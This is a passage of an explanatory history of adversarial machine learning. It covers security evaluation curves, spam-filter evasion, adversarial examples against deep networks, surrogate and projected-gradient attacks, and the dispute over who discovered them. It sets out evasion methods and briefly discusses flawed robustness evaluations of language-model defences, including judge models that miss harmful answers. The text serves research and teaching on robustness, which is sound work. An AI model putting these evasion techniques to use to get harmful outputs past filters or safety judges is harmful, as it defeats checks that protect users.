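| Budget | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
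| 1 | 80% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | 40% | 80% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% |

This is the complete curve, and maximum-confidence attacks would give the same one if they always found the best change. Biggio and Roli's objection is a good one against reporting only the average, but not against minimum-distance attacks as such. The average hides that A fails on three of the five images at a budget of 2, while B fails on none.

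Carlini and colleagues recommend building the curve this way because it takes less computation. The designer searches once per image and sorts the distances, whereas an attack with a fixed budget normally has to be run again for every budget. They call the mean or median distance the most useful single number, but they prefer the whole plot.

Neither method provides the guarantee that Biggio and Roli describe unless the search is perfect. If a change of size 2 would make classifier A misclassify an image, but the search finds only a change of size 3, A's accuracy at a budget of 2 will appear to be 60% instead of 40%. A maximum-confidence attack that misses the same change will produce the same error.

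### Where confidence still matters

The curve in the example measures accuracy at one fixed threshold. The Cagliari spam experiment measured AUC10%, which covers many thresholds and so depends on how far each email's score fell. AUC10% cannot be computed from only the smallest change that gets each email past one threshold.

Confidence also matters when the attacker uses a surrogate. Suppose the surrogate and the target both accept inputs that score below zero, and their scores for the same input differ by up to 0.5. A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the surrogate accepts the sample, perhaps at −0.01, and the target may then score it 0.49 and block it. If the attacker continues to −0.8, the target's score will be at most −0.3. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that attacks through a surrogate use samples that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence.

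The JPEG defence shows how this can affect an evaluation. Its designers thought they couldn't attack it directly, so they ran a minimum-distance attack on the network without the compression and tested the resulting images on the full system. When Pintor and colleagues repeated this test, accuracy was 74%. It fell to 1% when they changed the attack to aim for confident errors and to account for the compression. The second change probably mattered more, since two automatic attacks that pushed further into the wrong class but ignored the compression left accuracy at 51% and 70%.

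An attacker has a similar reason to go well past the boundary when a defence rejects doubtful inputs or makes random choices. Biggio and Roli point out that Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence attacks to break several defences designed against minimal changes. Maximum-confidence attacks are therefore better when the attacker is uncertain about the system. If she knows it exactly and the threshold is fixed, maximum-confidence and minimal-change attacks should give the same curve.

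### Choosing an attack today

Designers can now choose from many attacks, and the inventors of each new one usually claim that it beats earlier ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, explain that the comparisons behind these claims often give the attacks different settings and different numbers of calls to the classifier, which can unfairly favour one attack. They compared more than 100 implementations, in over 800 configurations, on networks trained on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Very few attacks outperformed all the others. Many implementations had faults that stopped them finding better solutions or running at all.

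Knowing which attack an evaluation used is little help in judging its quality, because two implementations of the same attack may not be equally good. The benchmark helps a designer choose a strong attack to start with. But its results come from image classifiers, and an attack that does well against them may still fail against a new defence that hides its gradients.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that, after a decade of research, even resistance to small changes in images remains largely unsolved, and many evaluations still lack rigour. They think the move to large language models, which generate text instead of choosing among fixed classes, makes these problems worse. The original evaluations of some language model defences have also overestimated how robust those defences were.

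The difficulty arises partly because the quantities in a security evaluation curve are no longer clear. With images, the designer can measure attack strength as the size of the change and damage as the share of wrong answers. With a language model, the attacker is usually allowed to write anything, so there is no natural scale of strength. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. If the defence filters answers using a model similar to the judge, both can miss the same harmful answers, and the defence can get a nearly perfect score despite letting them through. Companies also update their models without saying so, and then nobody can repeat the test.

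Rando and colleagues consider the objection that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, much as Gilmer and colleagues urged in 2018. Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real danger is worthwhile even if nobody can define the harm precisely. For scientific progress, though, they would rather have narrow, exactly defined problems, on which researchers can tell whether a defence has improved. Biggio drew a similar contrast in his 2025 keynote. He said that progress on the older, clearly defined problems was still small after more than twenty years because reliable evaluation is difficult.

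### A checklist for reading an evaluation

A reader can look for most of these faults without rerunning the experiment:

1. Find the description of the attacker. It should cover her goal, knowledge and capability, and she should know how the defence works.
2. Look for an attack designed against this particular defence. A long table of standard attacks with default settings is a poor substitute.
3. Follow the curve to the end. Accuracy should keep falling as the permitted change grows, and an unlimited attack should always succeed. If there is only an average distance, ask for the individual ones.
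4. Compare the attacks with one another. Be suspicious if an attack without gradients does better than one with them, or if one step does better than many.
5. Check that more steps wouldn't have helped, and that the results count an image as misclassified if any of the attacks succeeded on it.
6. If the defence makes random choices or includes a step without a useful gradient, find out how the attack dealt with this.
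7. Look up the accuracy on unaltered inputs. If the defence can reject inputs, check how many legitimate ones it turns away.
8. Read the accuracy under attack as the most the classifier might achieve, and search for later attempts to break it. These are more likely if the designers have released their code and the trained model. Even so, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

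## Comparing the 2013 deep-network results with earlier evasion work

Spam researchers published attacks on trained classifiers nine years before anyone reported that deep networks misclassify slightly altered images. Whether the later work was new depends on what each group showed, which changes to the input it allowed, and how it explained the result.

### Two attacks on spam filters

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, attacked naive Bayes, then the standard kind of spam filter. Naive Bayes learns how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail. To score an email, it adds up

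log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)]

over all the words it looks for, plus a constant. Here xᵢ records whether word i is present. Since the score is a sum with one term per word, this is a linear classifier, like the five-word filter.

The attacker knows the whole filter and makes the lowest-cost changes that get an email through, as long as they cost less than the 20 she gains. In one version of the experiment, she can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. In another, she adds words at a cost of 0.1 per character. In a third, she replaces words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each.

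The team tested the attack on mail from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam emails. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them before the attack. It missed all 481 when the attacker could add words, 477 when each added character counted against her, and 408 when she could only substitute synonyms. A second filter, designed to anticipate her changes, missed 93, 94 and 164 in the same three cases. But she was still trying to fool the original filter, so these figures don't show how the second one would do against an attack aimed at it.

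Dalvi and colleagues then let the contest run for several rounds. After each round, the attacker trained a naive Bayes copy of the current filter on the filter's decisions and used the copy to plan the next attack. This is an early use of a surrogate classifier, although the team didn't measure how often an attack on the copy also fooled the filter.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker sees only whether a message gets through, which she can find out by writing to a test account. She starts with the spam email she wants to send and a legitimate email that the filter accepts. She then works backwards:

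1. List every word that is in one email but not the other. Changing all of these words would turn the spam into the legitimate email.
2. Undo the changes one at a time, keeping each one undone if the message still gets through.
3. Try replacing two of the remaining changes with a single new one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither helps.

Lowd and Meek proved that the resulting message never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, and that the number of test messages stays manageable as the vocabulary grows. The attacker doesn't need to learn the weights, and even finding out whether a particular word can ever affect the decision can be too hard in practice.

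They tried this on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which is closely related to logistic regression. When the attacker could use 23,000 dictionary words, she typically changed 23 words to evade naive Bayes and 10 to evade maximum entropy, and never needed more than 50% above the minimum number of changes. But she typically had to send 261,000 test messages to the naive Bayes filter and 119,000 to the maximum entropy filter. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut this to 25,000 and 10,000 but required a few more changes. These figures exclude the runs in which she never found a word that affected the decision, 16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy.

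Neither team needed gradients, since both attacked linear classifiers.

### Small changes to pictures

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied what deep networks learn. Earlier researchers had tried to interpret single units (artificial neurons) by collecting the images that activated each one most strongly. Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of units gave groups of images that were just as coherent. They then asked whether a network's answer would stay the same if an image changed slightly. They expected it would, since a tiny change doesn't turn one object into another.

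For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong class l chosen in advance, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white. The first is awkward to handle directly, because f(x) is just a class label and gives the search no direction. The team therefore used the network's loss for class l, which is low when the network is confident in that class:

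minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The number c sets how much the size of the change counts, and the team varied it to find a close image that the network still put in class l. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, which uses the gradients at recent points to estimate how the function curves and choose better steps. Like gradient descent, it can miss the best solution.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the search to alter the background or the structure of the object, but the changes were almost invisible. On AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition, the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σrᵢ²/m), averaged 0.0065 over 64 images on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels out of 255. The paper shows various pictures that AlexNet classifies as ostriches after such changes. The attack also worked on a network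 with about a billion parameters, trained on images from YouTube. Szegedy and colleagues report that for every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original. They illustrate this with examples but don't report a test with viewers.

The most detailed experiments in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" used smaller classifiers trained on MNIST digits. The table shows the average change to the training images that reduced each classifier's accuracy on them to zero.

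| Classifier | Ordinary test error | Average change per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, extremely strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 |

Random noise does far less harm than adversarial perturbations. Even when noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly. One of the linear classifiers was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers, so the 2013 paper's own results show that the weakness isn't peculiar to deep networks.

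### Fooling a second network

Szegedy and colleagues also tested each classifier on the images they had crafted for the others. The network with 200 units per layer misclassified 6.6% of the images crafted for the one with 100, which in turn misclassified 20.3% of those crafted for the 200-unit network. Across all pairs, the rates ranged from 2% to 87%, with the highest between two linear classifiers. Some of these figures overstate the effect. The linear classifier with the strongest penalty misclassified 21.1% of the images crafted for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images.

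In a second test, they split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and one on the second. They then crafted images to fool one of the first two networks and tested the other networks on them.

| Images shown | Errors by a different-sized network trained on the same half | Errors by a same-sized network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
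| As crafted, average change 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| With the change enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| With random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Few of the smallest changes also fooled the network trained on other data, though more did than random noise would explain. Many more did when the changes were enlarged, which fits the earlier evasion work's advice to aim for confident errors when attacking through a surrogate.

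In the PDF attack of September 2013, the surrogate was always the same type of classifier as the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer between different designs, including between linear classifiers and neural networks. They also trained two of their networks on sets of images that did not overlap.

### Pockets or straight lines

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability. Random testing would almost never find one, but the pockets might be so densely spread that nearly every image has one close by, just as every real number has a rational number close by. They presented this as a possible explanation and said they had no deep understanding of how common the pockets are.

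They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change. For layer k, they found a number Lₖ such that

‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

where φₖ is the layer's output. The limits for the eight main layers range from 2.75 to 11. Multiplied together, they come to almost 800,000, even without the network's normalisation steps. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that a small change can have such a large effect. A low enough limit would prove that it can't, and the team suggested penalising high limits during training.

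A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea of pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. If an attacker may change each of n features by up to ε, she can push each one in the direction that its weight favours. With an average absolute weight of m, this moves a linear score by

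εmn

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by 0.007, the score moves by about 10.5, although no single value has changed noticeably.

Deep networks aren't linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear around the current image and took a single step:

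η = ε sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the loss used in training, and η is the change. This fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs a long search. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it caused a linear classifier to misclassify 99.9% of the digits and a deep network 89.4%. It was also fast enough to use throughout training. Adversarial training reduced the deep network's error rate on such images to 17.9%, though only against the one-step attack used in training.

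The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If the direction of a change matters more than its end point, the same change can fool any classifier with similar weights, and classifiers that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by crafting images to fool a deep network and giving them to a linear classifier. When both classifiers were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

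"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is less convincing when it calls RBF networks resistant. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, and the paper bases its conclusion on the network's very low confidence in those wrong answers. The attack also took only one step. In the 2013 PDF experiment, a multi-step attack had evaded SVMs with an RBF kernel, so a stronger attack might have been more effective against the RBF network too.

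### The five papers side by side

| | Dalvi and colleagues | Lowd and Meek | Biggio and colleagues | Szegedy and colleagues | Goodfellow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public appearance | August 2004 | August 2005 | September 2013 | December 2013 | December 2014 |
| Classifier | Linear | Linear | Linear and RBF SVMs; networks with one hidden layer | Linear; networks with two hidden layers; deep networks | Linear; RBF networks; deep networks |
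| Gradients | Not needed | Not needed | Many steps | Many steps | One step |
| Objective | Cheapest change that evades the filter | The same, using only the filter's decisions | Most confident error | Smallest change that gives a chosen wrong class | Largest increase in the loss |
| Limit on changes | Cost of 20 per email | Words from a fixed list | Total change; in PDF files, additions only | Pixels stay between black and white | At most ε per pixel |
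| Would a person notice? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the digit; doesn't matter for PDF files | Hardly | Not in the photograph shown; yes in the digits |
| Transfer | Attacks planned on a copy; no transfer rate | Not tested | To the same type of classifier, trained on other data | Between designs and between training sets | Between designs, with an explanation |
| Proposed cause | The filter ignores the attacker's response to it | None | Regions with little training data | Rare but dense pockets | Nearly linear behaviour with many features |
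| Proposed defence | A filter that anticipates the changes | None | Tighter boundaries around legitimate data, or training on attacks | Training on adversarial examples; limits on each layer | Training on one-step adversarial examples |

### Differences of degree

Szegedy and colleagues' attack poses an optimisation problem closer to that of Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 spam work than to that of Biggio and colleagues' PDF attack, published three months earlier. Dalvi and colleagues had also looked for the smallest change that would evade the classifier, measured by its cost to the spammer. Biggio and colleagues considered this objective but rejected it because a designer could stop such an attack by moving the threshold slightly. Even so, both kinds of attack can produce the same security evaluation curve.

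The solvers are also closely related. Biggio and colleagues listed L-BFGS among the methods that could solve their problem, but chose plain gradient descent. The chain rule they applied to a network with one hidden layer works just as well for eight layers. They also suggested adding simulated attacks to the training data but didn't test this.

The 2013 deep-network results went much further in scale. Earlier evasion work had tested a detector with 100 keywords and a linear classifier trained on 100 digits. Nobody could have worked out from those results that the leading image-recognition network would fail after changes of less than two grey levels per pixel.

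Goodfellow and colleagues happened to use the same task as the 2013 digit example, telling threes from sevens, to illustrate their attack on a linear classifier. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. It could change every pixel by up to 0.25, or up to 196 in total over 784 pixels. The 2013 attack was limited to a total change of 19.6, a tenth as much, but could make large changes to a few pixels.

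The best attack on a linear classifier depends on how one measures the change to the input. Lowd and Meek had shown that if features can take any value and the measure is a weighted sum of the changes to all features, the attacker can do best by altering a single feature, the one with the largest classifier weight relative to its weight in the sum. If the measure is the largest change to any one feature, as in the fast gradient sign method, the attacker should alter every feature. The spam researchers limited the number of words because each one was a burden to the spammer. This led them to attacks with a few obvious changes rather than the many tiny ones that make an altered photograph look untouched.

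### A difference of kind

A person can see that a spammer has written "che4p" for "cheap" and still understand the advertisement. A spam filter that adds up word weights misses the substitution, but nobody had supposed that such a filter read text the way people do.

An image classifier receives the same pixels that a person looks at. If two pictures look the same to a person but the network calls one a bus and the other an ostrich, the network's function differs from human perception even for images almost identical to ordinary ones. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, computer-vision researchers often measured how similar two images look by how close they are in a network's internal features. This measure can't be reliable if the network treats two indistinguishable images as entirely different objects. A spam attack with visible changes could not have shown this.

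Imperceptibility also helps show that an image classifier is wrong, because the correct class of a picture depends on what people see in it. If people can't see the change, the correct class must be the same as before. When Biggio and colleagues used the density term on their digit, the final image looked like a mixture of a three and a seven, so it isn't obvious that "seven" was a wrong answer. By contrast, an advertisement is still spam after the spammer adds 20 words, and a malicious PDF file is still malicious however it looks.

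The change doesn't always have to be invisible for this purpose. With ε = 0.25, a pixel can change by 64 grey levels, which is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still read the digits. These images are more like the reworded spam, because the change is visible but leaves the meaning intact.

Szegedy and colleagues were studying how networks generalise, and didn't describe an attacker or what one might gain. They trained a network on adversarial examples and measured its error rate on ordinary digits. It fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a penalty on large weights. A spam-filter designer would first have wanted to know whether the new network was harder to fool, but they didn't report this.

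## Judging whether adversarial examples were discovered or rediscovered

The statement that deep-learning researchers rediscovered adversarial examples could mean any of these:

- Research on attacks against learning algorithms began well before 2013.
- Someone had already shown that deep networks misclassify images after tiny changes.
- Deep-learning researchers later reinvented techniques that security researchers were already using.

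In "Wild Patterns", Biggio and Roli argue that the field is older and that later researchers reinvented some of its techniques. They don't claim that anyone had shown the effect in deep networks before Szegedy and colleagues, and they refer to "the discovery of adversarial examples against deep networks". When they compare that discovery with their team's gradient attack, also published in 2013, they call it a "parallel discovery" that started from different premises.

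### The starting date

Biggio and Roli are right about the age of the field. Dalvi and colleagues attacked spam filters in 2004, and Biggio and Roli mention that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers earlier.

It is harder to tell how many researchers had the date wrong. Biggio and Roli list eleven papers on deep networks that, in their view, implicitly accept 2014 as the start, but they don't quote any of them, so the reader has to take their interpretation on trust. One of the eleven is a 2017 paper on surrogate models by Papernot and colleagues. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both that paper and Szegedy and colleagues' paper. In slides for a lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) had already begun his timeline of adversarial examples with Dalvi and colleagues' spam paper.

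Still, the mistake is easy to find elsewhere. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, based on slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon in November 2014, presents Szegedy and colleagues' paper as the first on what people now call adversarial examples. Slides for a University of Washington course made a similar claim in 2021.

Both are correct about the name. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, credits Szegedy and colleagues with introducing the term and drawing deep-learning researchers' attention to the problem. But a student who reads that Szegedy and colleagues "first introduced" adversarial examples could easily conclude that nobody had fooled a classifier this way before.

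### Two routes to the same result

Both sides have described how they came to their results. Biggio and Roli say that the Cagliari team got the idea while reading Šrndić and Laskov's claim that a nonlinear PDF detector was almost impossible to evade. The team asked what would happen if an attacker designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier, and realised that the gradient shows which features to change. They then extended their 2010 work, which had treated the evasion of linear classifiers as an optimisation problem. Šrndić and Laskov's paper appeared in 2013, so the team had the idea that year, or shortly before if they saw a draft.

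In an undated interview published by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI systems, Szegedy says he discovered adversarial examples in 2011 and set them aside for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Wojciech Zaremba then proposed a joint paper on various odd properties of neural networks. Several people dropped out or decided their own material wasn't interesting enough, and the paper ended up mostly about adversarial examples.

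This is one man's recollection, given years later, and he doesn't say which network he was working with or how small the changes were. His account explains why a paper now famous for one finding has such a general title. If he is right about the date, he saw the effect before the Cagliari team had the idea for its attack, and before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012. But he published three months after the Cagliari team. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, because others can't check or use an unpublished result.

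According to both accounts, neither group took the idea from the other. The Cagliari team wanted to get malicious files past a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what a network had learned.

In the "Wild Patterns" timeline, Biggio and Roli date each paper by its peer-reviewed publication, so the Cagliari attack appears under 2013 and the paper by Szegedy and colleagues under 2014, although the second was publicly available in December 2013. The rule is reasonable and they apply it to everyone, but it makes a three-month gap look like a year. Goodfellow dates both papers to 2013.

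### Did Papernot and colleagues reinvent the surrogate?

Biggio and Roli's first example of a reinvented technique is the surrogate classifier. In 2017, Papernot and colleagues attacked image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. According to *When DNNs go wrong* (2017), a blog post that quotes their paper, each company trained its model automatically, and the attackers could only submit inputs and see the predicted class. They trained a surrogate on these predictions, crafted adversarial examples against it, and submitted them to the hosted model.

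*When DNNs go wrong* presents this as an advance on techniques that needed the full training set or the network's hidden weights. That may be a fair description of earlier attacks on deep networks, but it doesn't fit the security literature:

| Earlier attack | What the attacker used |
|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | A copy of the spam filter, trained on the filter's own decisions |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Only whether each test message got through, with no copy |
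| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | A surrogate of the same type as the target, trained on 100 other files |
| Šrndić and Laskov, 2014 | A surrogate of a different type, used against a public service |

The idea of training a substitute and attacking it instead of the target was therefore at least thirteen years old. Papernot and colleagues' surrogate attack on distillation relied on the same idea.

Other parts of the 2017 work were new. Papernot and colleagues chose their queries so that the answers would improve the surrogate. Biggio and Roli acknowledge this, adding only that nobody had yet compared the method with established algorithms for choosing informative queries. The targets were also commercial systems that hid even the type of model, and Papernot and colleagues call their experiments "the first correctly blinded experiments concerning adversarial examples". Šrndić and Laskov had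 also attacked somebody else's system, PDFrate, but they knew a good deal about its features.

That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker facing an image classifier also knows the features, which are the pixels. It is fair to say that Papernot and colleagues took an existing idea, whether or not they knew where it came from, and made it work with less information against a harder target.

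Biggio and Roli's account of who came first also needs correcting. They say that the 2013 PDF experiment was the first to show that attacks transfer between learning algorithms, and that Papernot and colleagues later showed it for deep networks. But the surrogates in the PDF experiment were always of the same type as the target, as Biggio and Roli say later. It was Szegedy and colleagues who tested transfer between different kinds of classifier. If training a copy on the target's outputs is enough to count, Dalvi and colleagues did it before any of them.

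### Did Madry and colleagues reinvent projected gradients?

The other main example is an attack that takes many gradient steps and moves the input back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Biggio and Roli say that Aleksander Madry and colleagues rediscovered it in a paper published in 2018. The resemblance is clear when the two update rules are side by side. The 2013 attack on PDF detectors repeats

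x ← P(x − t∇F/‖∇F‖)

and the 2018 attack repeats

x ← P(x + α sign(∇J))

P moves x to the nearest permitted point, and t and α set the step length. The 2013 attacker tries to lower F, while the 2018 attacker tries to raise J, the network's training loss. The loops are otherwise the same, except that the sign function in the 2018 attack changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits a limit on the largest change to any one pixel.

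Neither group invented this loop. Projected gradient descent is a standard way to solve constrained optimisation problems, and anyone who formulates evasion as such a problem is likely to try it. Madry's group seems to agree. Their blog post *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples* describes the various attacks as different optimisation algorithms for one underlying problem, and lists projected gradient descent among them.

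Alexey Kurakin and colleagues used the 2013 loop on deep networks before Madry and colleagues did. In the timeline in his 2025 keynote, Biggio credits Kurakin and colleagues with the basic iterative attack in 2016, and says that Madry and colleagues improved it by adding noise to the input before the first step. So if someone in deep learning reinvented the loop, it was probably Kurakin and colleagues.

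The added noise is a small change that can matter a lot. In the earlier example with two features, the attack without the density term failed on file B, which started at (2.5, 1), on the wrong side of a malicious support vector. Suppose that random noise first moves B to (3.3, 1), just past that support vector. With the same step length of 1.2 and the same limit of 2 on the total change, the attack now goes like this:

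| Point reached | Score |
|---|---|
| (3.30, 1.00), after the noise | 1.02 |
| (4.48, 1.22), after one step | 0.25 |
| (4.42, 1.58), after two steps | 0.11 |
| (4.28, 1.91), after three steps | −0.04 |

The SVM accepts the file after the third step. Noise in another direction would have left B stuck, so an attacker would normally try several random starts and keep the best result. The Cagliari team addressed the same difficulty in 2013 by using the density term, which needs a collection of legitimate samples.

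The term "rediscovery" fits only the attack used in Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper. Their larger contribution was a defence. Biggio's keynote credits them with the first adversarial training that withstood many different attacks, whereas earlier researchers had defended against one particular attack or only suggested training on simulated attacks.

Biggio and Roli have a better case in malware detection. They complain that a 2017 paper by Grosse and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples for Malware Detection*, makes the examples look like a new threat, although researchers had been publishing attacks on malware detectors for years. The older work had the same application, so we can't say that deep-learning researchers were asking a different question. The disagreement doesn't seem to have lasted, since Kathrin Grosse later worked with the Cagliari team and co-wrote a sequel to "Wild Patterns"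 that covers poisoning.

### Credit from deep-learning researchers

The best evidence for the parallel account comes from Goodfellow, who stood to lose credit by it because he co-wrote the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. His 2016 slides list Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 ("fool spam filter"), then Biggio and colleagues in 2013 ("fool neural nets"), and then Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 ("fool ImageNet classifiers imperceptibly"). He credited his own paper only with what it added. Goodfellow (2017) showed the same timeline in a talk about three months before "Wild Patterns" first appeared. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, he calls the two gradient attacks of 2013 concurrent work.

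Biggio and Roli cite one of his talks to support their account of the different premises, and they thank him for comments on their timeline. This acknowledgment shows that the two sides were talking to each other and that nobody was hiding the earlier work, though it doesn't prove that he agreed with every entry.

In slides for a talk, Carlini (2018) also cites the Cagliari paper first, ahead of Szegedy and colleagues, when he defines an adversarial example. In the post *A Brief Introduction to Adversarial Examples*, Madry's group write that people have studied such attacks since at least 2004, that work on image classifiers existed in 2006, and that the subject attracted much more attention from 2013, when researchers pointed out that neural networks were vulnerable too. Notes for an MIT course on deep learning refer students to this post.

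By the time Biggio and Roli's survey came out in a journal in 2018, some of the best-known researchers on the deep-learning side accepted most of its account of the field's history. Those who still traced the field to Szegedy and colleagues had mostly entered it later or mentioned its origins only in passing.

### Who gains from which account

Biggio and Roli's survey covers the history of their own work. In it, they name the 2013 Cagliari paper as the first to attack nonlinear classifiers on handwritten digits and the first to show transfer, and both claims need qualifying. They also had a commercial connection to the subject, as the accepted manuscript lists a second affiliation for both of them with Pluribus One, a company in Cagliari whose website hosts an online version of the timeline. None of this makes the history wrong, and readers can check most of it from the dates of the papers.

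Event hosts, as one might expect, also describe the other side generously. ACM's *Adversarial Machine Learning with Ian Goodfellow*, a page advertising one of his talks, credits him with "the first defenses against adversarial examples". This can be true only if the term excludes altered spam, because Dalvi and colleagues built a filter to withstand it in 2004. Scale AI introduces Szegedy as the discoverer of adversarial examples. Speaker biographies are poor evidence of who came first, but many more people read them than read surveys in *Pattern Recognition*.

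### How recent histories tell it

Tekeste and colleagues' 2026 survey calls the 2014 starting date "a widespread misconception". This agrees with Biggio and Roli, but the survey follows "Wild Patterns" so closely that it offers them little independent support. It repeats that paper's list of workshops and its wrong date for the Dagstuhl meeting. It also lists several publications that appear to accept 2014 as the start, and mistakenly includes "Wild Patterns" among them.

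Their history then credits Madry and colleagues with proposing projected gradient descent as an attack, although it is one of the techniques that Biggio and Roli said others had rediscovered. The starting date is evidently easier to correct than the credit for each technique, since researchers know an attack by the name used in the paper they learned it from. Tekeste and colleagues reasonably add that researchers across computing recognised the field only from 2014 onwards.

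Biggio has argued hardest for the older work, but his wording has varied. On a slide of his 2025 keynote titled "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", he writes that Szegedy and colleagues "independently re-discovered" adversarial examples. In the timeline on the next slide, he calls their work an independent discovery of a particular kind of adversarial example in deep networks. A later slide is headed "2014: The Discovery of Adversarial Examples", and he divides the history into a decade before Szegedy and colleagues' paper and a decade after it.

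The keynote also repeats the mistaken claim that the classifier in the 2013 digit example was nonlinear. The mistake matters for priority because a gradient attack on a nonlinear image classifier would have been closer to what Szegedy and colleagues did three months later.

Awards don't settle who discovered adversarial examples, because juries give them for influence, and a paper can be influential without being first. Biggio (2022), in *AI Security*, lists a Test of Time award from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and a best paper award and medal from *Pattern Recognition*. The ICML award went to a 2012 paper on poisoning SVMs, so it has no bearing on who first evaded a neural network. The journal's award went to "Wild Patterns" and honours the survey as a whole. On the other side of the dispute, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* was runner-up for ICLR's Test of Time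 award in 2024.

### What would count as discovery

People who disagree about the word often agree about the facts. The answer depends on what a discovery requires:

| Requirement | Best claim |
|---|---|
| First published attack that evades a learned classifier | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 |
| First published attack of this kind on a neural network | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 |
| First published attack on a deep network, with changes people can hardly see | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
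| First general method for nonlinear classifiers | Biggio and colleagues, with Szegedy and colleagues three months behind and independent |
| First to see why it matters for security | Dalvi and colleagues, then Barreno and colleagues |
| First to see what it reveals about image recognition | Szegedy and colleagues |

The first row is less certain than it looks. Biggio and Roli cite other attempts to get past statistical spam filters from the same year, and spammers were presumably disguising words before any researcher wrote about it. If a fake finger counts as an altered input, the date is even earlier.

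The two groups' claims are closest in the row on general methods. Both groups used gradients to search for a change that fools the classifier, and either method works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly. The Cagliari team published first and explicitly presented its attack as a general one. Szegedy and colleagues applied theirs to much larger networks. A three-month lead is a weak reason to call one of the papers a rediscovery, since neither group knew of the other's work, and there is good reason to cite both.

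"Rediscovery" is the wrong word for the effect in deep networks, because nobody had already published an attack on a network that recognised photographs, and the spam and PDF results didn't imply that invisible changes would be enough to fool one. Someone who knew those results might well have guessed that an attacker could fool deep networks somehow, but even Szegedy and colleagues hadn't expected such small changes to work.

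"Rediscovered" fits the techniques better. Researchers reinvented surrogate models and repeated projected gradient steps, or at least used them without tracing them back to the security literature. Biggio and Roli say that such techniques were already known "to some extent", and that qualification is as important as the claim.

### Did the missing citations do any harm?

Neglecting a citation is unfair to the people who did the work, but it is harder to show that it also slowed research. Biggio and Roli's most specific complaint is about the minimum-distance attacks that newcomers adopted from Szegedy and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner broke several defences designed against such attacks. The 2013 PDF paper had already explained why an attacker would go further than the minimum, so a designer who had read it would have had good reason to test against stronger attacks.

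Distillation is a similar case. The PDF experiments, published three years before the conference paper on distillation, had already shown that a nearly flat score can make a neural network look secure.

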